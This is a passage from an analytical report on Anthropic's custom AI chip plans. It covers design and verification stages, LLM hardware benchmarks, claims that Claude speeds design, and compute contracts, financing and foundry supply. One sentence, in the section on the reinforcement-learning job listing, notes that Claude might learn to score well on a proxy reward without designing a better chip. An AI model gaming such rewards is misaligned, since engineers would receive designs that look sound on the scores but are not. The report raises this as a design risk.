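
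| Stage | What happens | Rough duration | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and performance model | Engineers decide what the chip contains and estimate its speed | 3–6 months | Yes |
| Logic | They describe the circuits in a hardware description language | 6–9 months | Yes |
| Verification | They look for mistakes in that description | 9–15 months | Yes, perhaps more than any other stage |
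| Physical layout | They place the circuits on the silicon and connect them with wires | 6–9 months | Partly |
| Tape-out | They make final checks and send the design to the foundry | 2–4 weeks | A little |
| Manufacture of the first chips | The foundry makes the processors, and a packaging firm joins them to their memory | 4–6 months | Hardly |
| Testing of the first chips | Engineers look for faults and measure the chip's speed | 3–6 months | Partly |
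| Volume production | The foundry makes the first large batch | 4–6 months | Hardly |

A performance model is a program that estimates how fast a planned chip would run Claude. Engineers use it to compare designs, for example one with more memory and one with more multiplying units. Claude can write these programs and try many more designs than a small team could by hand.

A hardware description language, such as Verilog, looks like a programming language, but it describes circuits that all work at the same time. A program translates the description into logic gates, the small circuits that compute "and", "or" and "not". Layout software then places the gates, which must be close enough together for signals to arrive in time. At 1.5 billion clock cycles a second, a signal has about 0.67 nanoseconds. If it arrives late, the engineers move the gates or change the logic and run the layout software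 again, which can take hours or days. An AI model can choose better changes to try, but it still has to wait for the software.

An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers, and each takes the foundry a day or more. A customer can pay to move its chips ahead in the queue, but the foundry still has to make every layer.

If OpenAI's models had halved the 16 months it needed to reach Jalapeño's tape-out, the wait for its first installed systems would have fallen from 30 months to 22. One extra round of manufacturing and testing could add back most of those eight months. Claude's ability to find mistakes may therefore matter more to Anthropic than its speed at writing circuits.

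### A small circuit with a hidden mistake

Suppose two parts of a chip, A and B, share one connection to memory. A circuit called an arbiter decides which of them may use it in each clock cycle, and it must never grant both requests at once. The designer gives A priority. To keep B from waiting forever, the arbiter counts how often in a row it has refused B, and after 31 refusals it must let B go first. The designer writes:

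- grant A = request A
- grant B = request B and (not request A, or refusals = 31)

These rules work almost all the time. But if both parts make a request when the count is 31, the designer forgot to hold A back, so the arbiter grants both requests, which may corrupt the data.

In simulation, a program imitates the circuit while engineers send it requests and check the grants. If B makes a request in every cycle and A makes one at random in half of them, the mistake appears only after A has made 32 requests in a row, which takes about 8.6 billion cycles on average. A simulation of a whole large chip may run only 1,000 cycles a second, so finding the mistake would take about 99 days. Engineers would find this one sooner by testing the arbiter separately or by making A's requests more frequent. But a large chip has thousands of such rare situations, and nobody thinks of all of them.

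Engineers can also emulate the design by loading it onto field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. At 10 million cycles a second, an FPGA system would reach the arbiter's mistake in about 14 minutes. Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*, reports that the two companies used such a system to capture tens of trillions of cycles in days. Twenty trillion cycles would take more than 600 years at 1,000 a second, but a finished chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would complete them in less than four hours.

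### Proving that a mistake cannot happen

In formal verification, engineers state a property that the design must always have, and a program tries to prove it mathematically. For the arbiter, the property is that A and B never both have a grant. The program finds that the original rules break it when both parts make a request and the count is 31, and it shows the engineers a sequence of requests that leads there. They correct the first rule:

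- grant A = request A and not (request B and refusals = 31)

When both parts make a request, the arbiter now grants A only if the count is not 31, and B only if it is. These conditions cannot both hold, so the arbiter can never grant both requests. This proof covers every possible sequence of requests without running any of them.

A formal tool can use logic to prove that a circuit is correct, much as algebra can prove a rule for all numbers, so SiliconANGLE is wrong to describe formal verification as simulating every combination of operating conditions. Simulating every combination is possible for the arbiter, which has only 128 combinations of requests and counts. But a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and simulating a billion of them every second would take about 10²² years. A formal tool can still prove that the adder is correct. Large multipliers,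 which AI chip designers use by the thousand, are much harder for these tools to verify.

| Method | Speed on a large chip | What engineers can see | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Perhaps 1,000 cycles a second | Every signal | Only the situations that the tests produce |
| Emulation on FPGAs | Perhaps 10 million cycles a second | Mainly signals chosen in advance | Many more situations, including real software |
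| Formal verification | Does not run the chip cycle by cycle | A proof or an example of the failure | Every input, but only for the stated property, and mostly on small blocks |

A proof is useful only if the engineers choose the right properties to prove. An arbiter that never grants any request also never grants two at once, so they must also prove that B gets a grant within 32 cycles of making a request. A false assumption can also hide a fault. If the engineers set the tool to assume that A never makes more than ten requests in a row, it will find nothing wrong with the faulty arbiter.

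*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns of the same problem when language models write the properties, since a weak or misinterpreted property may still be provable. According to the survey, planting deliberate mistakes in a correct design and checking whether the properties expose them gives better evidence. For example, an engineer could put the original mistake back into the corrected arbiter. If the model's properties still hold, they are too weak to catch that mistake.

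### How often do first chips work?

Even experienced companies miss mistakes. Siemens, which sells verification software, reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of survey respondents working on custom and other non-reprogrammable chips said their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024, and that most needed several versions.

The 5% is only about 16 people, because Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 participants who worked on such chips. It also reports that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are late.

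The decline began before 2024. Success rates were between 30% and 33% in most surveys from 2010 to 2020, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. They then fell to 24% and later to 14%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. But the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so some of the drop since 2020 may come from asking different people.

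If the first version of a chip has a fault, engineers can sometimes work around it with software or fix it by changing only the wiring layers, which the foundry makes last. They should still plan for another attempt, particularly at Anthropic. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds the decline in first-version success especially pronounced among companies that used to buy their chips and now design them. Anthropic is making that change too, although its engineers must have worked on finished chips before.

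### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude's role

Anthropic was preparing to train Claude for this work before it confirmed its chip plan. A job-board copy of Anthropic's listing *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is dated July 13. The engineer would build sets of tasks with tools and automatic scoring, called environments, to teach Claude to write circuits, verify them and improve their layout. One task might give Claude the faulty arbiter and reward it for writing a property that exposes the mistake.

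SiliconANGLE reports that the effort will particularly emphasize formal verification, but the job advertisement mentions formal methods only as part of verification and as one of several useful skills. The job is also on a team that trains Claude to write code, not the chip team. Anthropic may want a model that is better at chip design for its customers to use as well as for its own work.

Reinforcement learning suits chip design because software can check many of the answers. But a model needs a great many attempts, and one layout run may take hours. The advertisement therefore asks for work on faster design tools and "proxy rewards", quick scores that stand in for slow ones. For example, a rough estimate of wire length could replace a full layout. Claude might then learn to score well on the estimate without designing a better chip.

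The chip team wants to learn where Claude helps. In its job advertisement for silicon engineers, Anthropic suggests building a workflow in which Claude reviews circuit descriptions, checks specifications for contradictions or identifies which parts of a design still need tests. The engineers would then report honestly on what Claude did and did not do.

#### The claim that Claude saves time

In November, Anthropic gave potential investors an estimate that Claude could help its 15-person team design chips faster than Nvidia or AMD. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's engineers also had to estimate those companies' workflows, so the comparison depends partly on guesses.

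Some reports make this sound more like a test result. 钛媒体's *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计*, a Chinese news item, says the engineers "found" (发现) that Claude could save time, though it also notes that the comparison used estimates. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨Anthropic向IPO投資者推介晶片設計能力*, a Hong Kong newspaper article, calls the saving significant but does not quantify it. 金融界's *Anthropic IPO前展示借助Claude加速芯片研发能力，称可缩短定制芯片研发时间* (2026) suggests that Claude could shorten a development plan from several years to months, but it gives no source for this and carries a notice that AI generated the article. No figure from Anthropic for the saving has appeared.

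The claim is weak evidence. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and its new team had not taken a chip from specification to production. Nvidia and AMD design more complicated products for many kinds of customers, so their projects could take longer even if Claude made no difference.

Their engineers probably use AI as well. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants in the Siemens survey used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods. Even so, Claude would have to beat what other companies already do with AI.

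### How well do language models design hardware?

*ChipBench* (2026), an independent test published in January, tested AI models on writing circuits in Verilog, correcting faulty ones and writing reference models, which are programs that calculate what a circuit should do. No AI model got more than 22.22% of the processor designs right. The AI models were better at correcting circuits than at writing them, but fewer than half of their reference models were right.

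Those models are now nearly a year old. More recently, *RTL-Interact* (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights to use chip-design software and tested it on CVDP, a large set of writing, debugging and verification tasks. In March, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) had described the best models' CVDP scores as relatively low. By October, the RTL-Interact model solved 48.7% of the tasks on the first try and 68.9% within five tries. It also completed 80.3% of the circuits on the first try in VerilogEval, an older and easier test.

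If the model's failures on CVDP had been random, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks within five tries. It must have failed some tasks almost every time, and just running it more often would not solve those. Claude is probably much larger than this model and may do considerably better, but these scores don't show how much better.

Checking the answers is difficult too. A circuit can pass every simulation in a benchmark and still contain a rare mistake like the one in the arbiter. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) therefore counts an answer as right only if a formal tool proves that it behaves exactly like a correct design. When Anthropic writes a new circuit, it will have no correct design to compare it with. If Claude wrote both the circuit and its reference model, it could misread the specification the same way in both, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Someone else should write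 the reference model, or at least check it carefully.

#### From a written brief to a finished layout

AI agents have already designed complete small chips. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor* in March that their agent had turned a 219-word brief into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours, without human help. The design runs at 1.48 billion cycles a second and scores roughly the same on a benchmark as a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011.

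The company that built the agent also wrote *Design Conductor*. Its follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (May 2026), says the first version of the agent needed a very precise specification and had trouble with architecture and signal timing. The models that version used may also have been trained on open designs for the same kind of processor. The newer agent took 80 hours to design an inference accelerator, which is closer to Anthropic's project.

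In November, *ChipOmni* (2026) described a larger chip. Without human intervention after the start, its agent designed a processor with memory and connections for other devices, and finished a layout of 224,181 standard logic cells that passed the usual physical checks. At perhaps ten transistors per cell, that is about 2 million transistors, not counting the memory. A large AI chip can have 100 billion, or 50,000 times as many. The ratio exaggerates the difference in difficulty because an AI chip repeats the same multiplying unit thousands of times. But an AI chip also needs very fast links to HBM and to other chips, and the *ChipOmni* processor had nothing comparable.

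All three projects ended with a layout file rather than a tested chip, but they make it plausible that Claude could design whole blocks of Anthropic's chip if engineers gave it clear specifications and checked the results.

#### An earlier dispute over AI and layout

Google's experience with AI in chip layout is a reason to be cautious about claims that outsiders cannot check. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could place a chip's large blocks in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used the method for its TPUs.

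Other researchers, including some at Google and the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results and found that older methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on other chips and had given it too little computing power. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum in 2024. Outsiders could not repeat the test on Google's TPU designs, which are secret. If Anthropic published only its own estimates of what Claude saved, outsiders would find them just as hard to check.

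More recent systems use language models to operate ordinary layout software. In *OpenLayout* (2026), one agent divides the job, another runs the software, and others read the software's reports, look for the causes of failures and suggest improvements. They repeat this until the wiring meets the foundry's rules and the signals arrive in time. That would save engineers much routine work, but the layout software still does most of the computing.

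### Could 15 people be enough?

Without a partner, 15 people would almost certainly be too few to design the chip. Suppose half of the industry's $500 million figure pays for engineers who cost $400,000 a year each. The design would then take about 625 engineer-years. Fifteen people working for 16 months, the time OpenAI needed to reach tape-out, would supply 20 engineer-years. Even if Claude made each of them ten times as productive, they would do less than a third of the work. The real figures could be very different, but the gap is large enough that the team would still be too small even if this estimate were far off. Anthropic had 15 people on the team in November and may hire more.

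Anthropic's engineers will probably keep the work that depends most on knowing Claude. They can choose the architecture and number formats, write the specifications and design the most important circuits, such as the matrix units. The advertisement also describes making quick trial layouts of a critical block in house. The team would learn early whether a circuit was too big or used too much power, without having to lay out the whole chip.

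A design partner would have to do most of the final layout and add the circuits that let the factory test each chip. The licensed connections to HBM and to other chips contain analog circuits, which general-purpose language models have had less chance to learn. Claude could help the team review all this work, but the partner's engineers and schedule would still limit the project's speed.

Claude may also need data that Anthropic doesn't have. Companies keep most advanced chip designs secret, so a general-purpose model's training data includes few of them. 金融界 reports that Anthropic has asked several makers of chip-design software for their proprietary data. One such company, Cadence, has started to offer its own models for chip-design agents. *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (Downing, 2026) reports Cadence's claim that these models give up to 30% better results than a general-purpose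 model. If that is right, Anthropic's engineers might do some of their work better with Cadence's models than with Claude.

Claude seems strongest at the software for the chip. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that one of its models shortened the software work for AMD's chip from as much as 12 months to about three days and wrote almost all the kernels. The three days covered only prompt processing for one model, so the comparison may overstate how much time Claude saved. But engineers can write and test kernels on an emulator before the first chips arrive, and a mistake in a kernel costs much less than one in the silicon because engineers can correct it in a software update.

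## Would its own chip make Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers?

With a working chip of its own, Anthropic would need fewer chips designed by Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. It would still depend on other companies for factories, memory, buildings and power. Its contracts also require it to pay for other companies' chips well into the 2030s.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

When Anthropic announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom on April 6, 2026, it called the deal its most significant computing commitment so far but gave no price. Later filings included figures for this deal and most of the others.

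| Supplier | Chip | Capacity, where known | Term | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion |
| Broadcom | TPU | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Five-year leases | $161.2 billion |
| Google and others | TPU | | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Estimated $125–150 billion |
| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 gigawatts | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion |
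| Microsoft | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | | November 2026 to mid-2033 | At least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | | Into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |
| AMD | MI450 | Up to 2 gigawatts | From the first half of 2027 | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | | | Up to $44.6 billion |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | | | $34.9 billion |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the SpaceX agreements and the later TPU capacity, and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives the total for the Broadcom leases. The figure of 5 gigawatts for Amazon is from inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and the amounts for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, are from the technology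 analyst Patience. Anthropic has also committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments vary widely, mainly because Anthropic left the figure blank in its October S-1 and journalists added up different sets of contracts. Forlini reached $542–567 billion by adding the later TPU capacity to $417 billion of other commitments. Kahn's total was as high as $750 billion, including chip leases. Anthropic filled in the figure on November 2 with $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

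The later TPU capacity appears to be in addition to this. Anthropic left it out of its table of obligations, and the payments depend on prices and on how much capacity arrives. Including it would bring the total to a little over $1 trillion.

About $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in.

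### Which contracts could Anthropic reduce?

If Anthropic worked at OpenAI's pace, it would use its first chips in early 2029. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft would then have between four and seven years left. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, but it can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Most of the five-year Broadcom leases would run until 2032 or later if they begin when the leased chips arrive.

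The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cancelling would save Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects Anthropic to give up this capacity first. But Anthropic may well have replaced it with long-term capacity before its own chip is ready.

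About $213.8 billion of the commitments reported on November 2 were subject to termination rights or to conditions that the supplier still had to meet, such as finding financing or a building. Lambda has already missed a lease deadline, and Patience reports that Anthropic may therefore terminate its $34.9 billion contract. Nscale still needs financing for up to $44.6 billion of capacity. These conditions let Anthropic leave a contract only if the supplier fails to meet them, and it could then lose capacity it was counting on.

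Anthropic Direct, the program for leasing computing capacity in dedicated data centers, leaves more room for an in-house chip. Anthropic secures the buildings early and postpones its choice of chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site owned by the data center company TeraWulf. The first production run in the unconfirmed October report, 260 megawatts of chips, could fit there. The lease also outlasts several generations of chips, so Anthropic could install TPUs first and its own chips later.

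That first run would replace only about 2% of what Anthropic has agreed to buy between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic's commitments in that period average about $117 billion a year, compared with the $2.6 billion a year estimated earlier for the first run. To replace 10%, Anthropic would need roughly 900,000 of its own chips, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts at 1,300 watts each.

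### Loans that pay for particular chips

Several suppliers help Anthropic pay for their own products. In the largest arrangement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of rent for chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot draw any of this in cash. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left a $1 billion note unpaid for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at the lower rate.

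The notes are expensive, but they let Anthropic use chips for years before it pays for them. They could cover about a quarter of the $161.2 billion in lease payments. For its own chips, Anthropic would have to pay the foundry and the memory maker in cash, or find another lender.

Other lenders may be cautious about financing a chip that only Anthropic uses. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, led by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for a company that exists only to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors puts the debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could claim on Broadcom's guarantee, and the company that owns the TPUs could lease them to somebody else. Anthropic's own chip would be much harder to lease out again, because other companies would have no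 software for it, so lenders would probably want a higher interest rate or a guarantee from a rich company.

Some of the investment suppliers have promised also depends on Anthropic using their chips. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their agreements. *AMD拿下Anthropic数百亿美元芯片大单，另将投资50亿美元获股权* reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic installs its GPUs. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it also reports that Google guaranteed some of Anthropic's data center deals to help it get TPUs, and that AMD was discussing similar guarantees. Google has also offered up to $20 billion more, which depends partly on revenue targets and on conditions in computing agreements with other companies.

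If Anthropic postponed AMD or Trainium chips to make room for its own, it might have to wait longer for some of this money. It could probably afford to wait, because its share sale in November added about $81 billion to its cash. The guarantees may be harder to replace than the investments, since the owner of a data center wants to know that somebody will pay the rent for 15 or 20 years.

### Suppliers that own shares and sell Claude

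Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own shares in it, sell Claude to their cloud customers and develop competing models. Rijo reports that Anthropic pays cloud companies a fee on nearly half of its sales. Having its own chip would not change this, because many businesses would still prefer to buy Claude through the cloud company they already use.

In the S-1, Anthropic warns that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" during a shortage. They could also learn about Anthropic's business from the computing it orders. Running its own chips in buildings leased from other companies would protect Anthropic from both risks for the work those chips handled. But TPUs in the same buildings would offer some of the same protection, since Google could not take them back for its own use while the lease lasted.

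The suppliers' shares give them little formal control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its Class N shares, whose holders are mainly strategic partners, have no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon's stake is limited to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own limit.

Owning shares also gives a supplier a reason to treat Anthropic well. Amazon values its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. If holding back chips reduced the investment's value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion, more than the $11 billion a year that Anthropic must spend with it on average.

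Some suppliers depend on Anthropic's orders far more than others. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier as a share of that supplier's revenue: 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Google's parent company, Alphabet, 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. Losing Anthropic as a customer would not do much harm to Google's revenue, but it would hurt Broadcom much more. Anthropic, for its part, could not quickly replace Google's TPUs.

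### What a chip designer still has to buy

| What Anthropic needs | With a TPU | With its own chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Google and Broadcom | Anthropic and a design partner, perhaps Broadcom |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Samsung, TSMC or another foundry |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | The same three companies |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | The foundry or a specialist firm |
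| Buildings and power | Google, or partners in Anthropic Direct | Partners in Anthropic Direct |
| Financing | Partly Broadcom and lenders it supports | Its own cash or new lenders |

The biggest change is in the first row, where Anthropic would replace Google. Anthropic could already replace Google in the buildings row without designing a chip.

Going directly to the owners of buildings may save more money than a new chip. 22V Research (2026) estimates that recent deals with Nscale and Lambda for Nvidia's Rubin chips cost about $16 million a year per megawatt, while a building with a power connection but no computers costs about $2 million. If the Broadcom leases cover the full 3.5 gigawatts, those TPUs cost about $9.2 million a year per megawatt. With the building, that makes $11.2 million, or 30% less than the Nvidia deals. (A megawatt of TPUs and a megawatt of Rubin chips do different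 amounts of work, so this is only a rough comparison.)

#### Memory and packaging

The memory shortage affects every AI chip. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and firm AI orders now take about half of the world's available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). HBM makes the shortage worse because each gigabyte takes roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

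Even a small run of chips needs a lot of HBM. If each of the 200,000 chips in the October report had 288 gigabytes, in eight stacks of 36 gigabytes, Anthropic would need 1.6 million stacks. The three memory makers all invested in Anthropic in May, which may help it get the stacks. But Nvidia, Google and AMD buy far more HBM than that and have bought it for years.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each HBM stack has more than a thousand data connections, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so the packaging firm usually mounts the two side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, and its packaging lines have been short of capacity for years. A chip from another foundry could avoid those lines only if that foundry or a specialist firm could package it equally well.

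### Samsung or TSMC?

TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at about 71% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about 7% for Samsung. TSMC also has much more experience with large AI chips, including the TPU and most of Nvidia's GPUs.

Neither Samsung nor TSMC publishes its yield, the share of working chips on each wafer. Press reports in late 2025 put Samsung's yield on its 2-nanometer process at roughly 50–60%, and TSMC's somewhat higher. Both companies have had a year to improve since then.

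Those reports mostly concern phone chips, which are much smaller than AI chips. A bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and a chip of one square centimeter has yield y, a chip of A square centimeters has yield

y^A

If the small chip had a yield of 60%, only 1.7% of chips eight times as large would have no defects. At a yield of 90%, 43% would have none. Designers reduce the problem by adding spare multiplying units, so that a chip with a few defects still works. They can also split the processor into smaller pieces, test each one and join only the good ones. But that makes packaging harder, and packaging is already scarce.

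Samsung's main attraction is that it may have more room for a new customer. It also makes HBM and does advanced packaging, so Anthropic could get the processor, memory and packaging from one company without coordinating three suppliers' schedules. Samsung might reserve memory for a customer that also used its foundry. However, Anthropic would then rely on Samsung for three scarce inputs, and a problem with any of them could stop production.

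Samsung's spare capacity may not last. Its contract with Broadcom, worth more than $200 billion through 2030, averages about $45 billion a year. That is more than three times the annual revenue of Samsung's foundry business at its late-2025 rate, so Samsung will have to expand greatly just to fill Broadcom's orders. If Broadcom is Anthropic's design partner, Anthropic's chip might use some of the capacity Broadcom has reserved. With another partner, Anthropic would have to compete for the remaining capacity.

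### More chips, or a place in another queue?

Anthropic's customers already notice the shortage. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. (Some of these limits come with the customer's plan, so a shortage of chips is not the only cause.)

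A custom chip could relieve this shortage if Samsung made it on production lines that would otherwise stand idle. The world would then have more AI chips, and Anthropic would get the extra ones. If TSMC made the chip instead, Anthropic would compete with Google, Nvidia and AMD for the same production capacity. A wafer that TSMC used for Anthropic's chip might otherwise have become TPUs, some of which Anthropic would have rented.

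Anthropic would have to compete for the same supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) whichever foundry it chose. Suppose Anthropic and its suppliers could get enough HBM for one million chips a year. If Anthropic used a fifth of that memory for its own chips, it would still have one million chips in total. If its own chips did 10% more work with the same memory, the whole fleet would do 2% more. Anthropic would gain much more if it could buy memory that its suppliers could not, and its connection with Samsung might make that possible.

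Power efficiency is a better reason to design a custom chip. A chip that did 50% more work per watt would let Anthropic do 50% more computing in a data center that already uses all its available power.

Any relief would also come late. Even customers of an established seller like AMD have to plan a gigawatt of computing 12 to 24 months ahead, according to its chief executive, Lisa Su. By 2029 the main shortage may be of something else, such as power. So for the next few years, a custom chip would mostly change Anthropic's place in the queue for scarce supplies, though it could bring real relief if Samsung has capacity to spare.

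### What could happen to Broadcom and its rivals

Analysts expect Anthropic to keep relying on Broadcom. In September, a month after Anthropic confirmed its chip team, 22V Research estimated that custom chips from Broadcom would grow to more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade, and that Nvidia's share would peak in 2027. Broadcom's custom chips include the TPU and could include one designed by Anthropic, so Broadcom might earn about as much from either chip.

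Investors also seemed unworried. Forlini reports that Broadcom's shares rose 3% on the day Anthropic published its S-1, which included the large leases. The chip plan was already public by then.

Liu thinks Anthropic could divide its orders differently, and rival design partners such as Marvell and MediaTek have more to gain if it does. But the first order would be small compared with Anthropic's leases with Broadcom, which average $32 billion a year. If a partner charged $10,000 for each of 200,000 chips, it would take in $2 billion.

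The greater risk for Broadcom comes when those leases end in the early 2030s. By then, Anthropic could have a second or third chip and engineers who know how to deal with a foundry directly, like those Meta gained when it bought Rivos. Anthropic could then pay Broadcom for a few parts and services instead of whole systems. But it would first need several good chips in a row, and Broadcom will keep selling it TPUs in the meantime.
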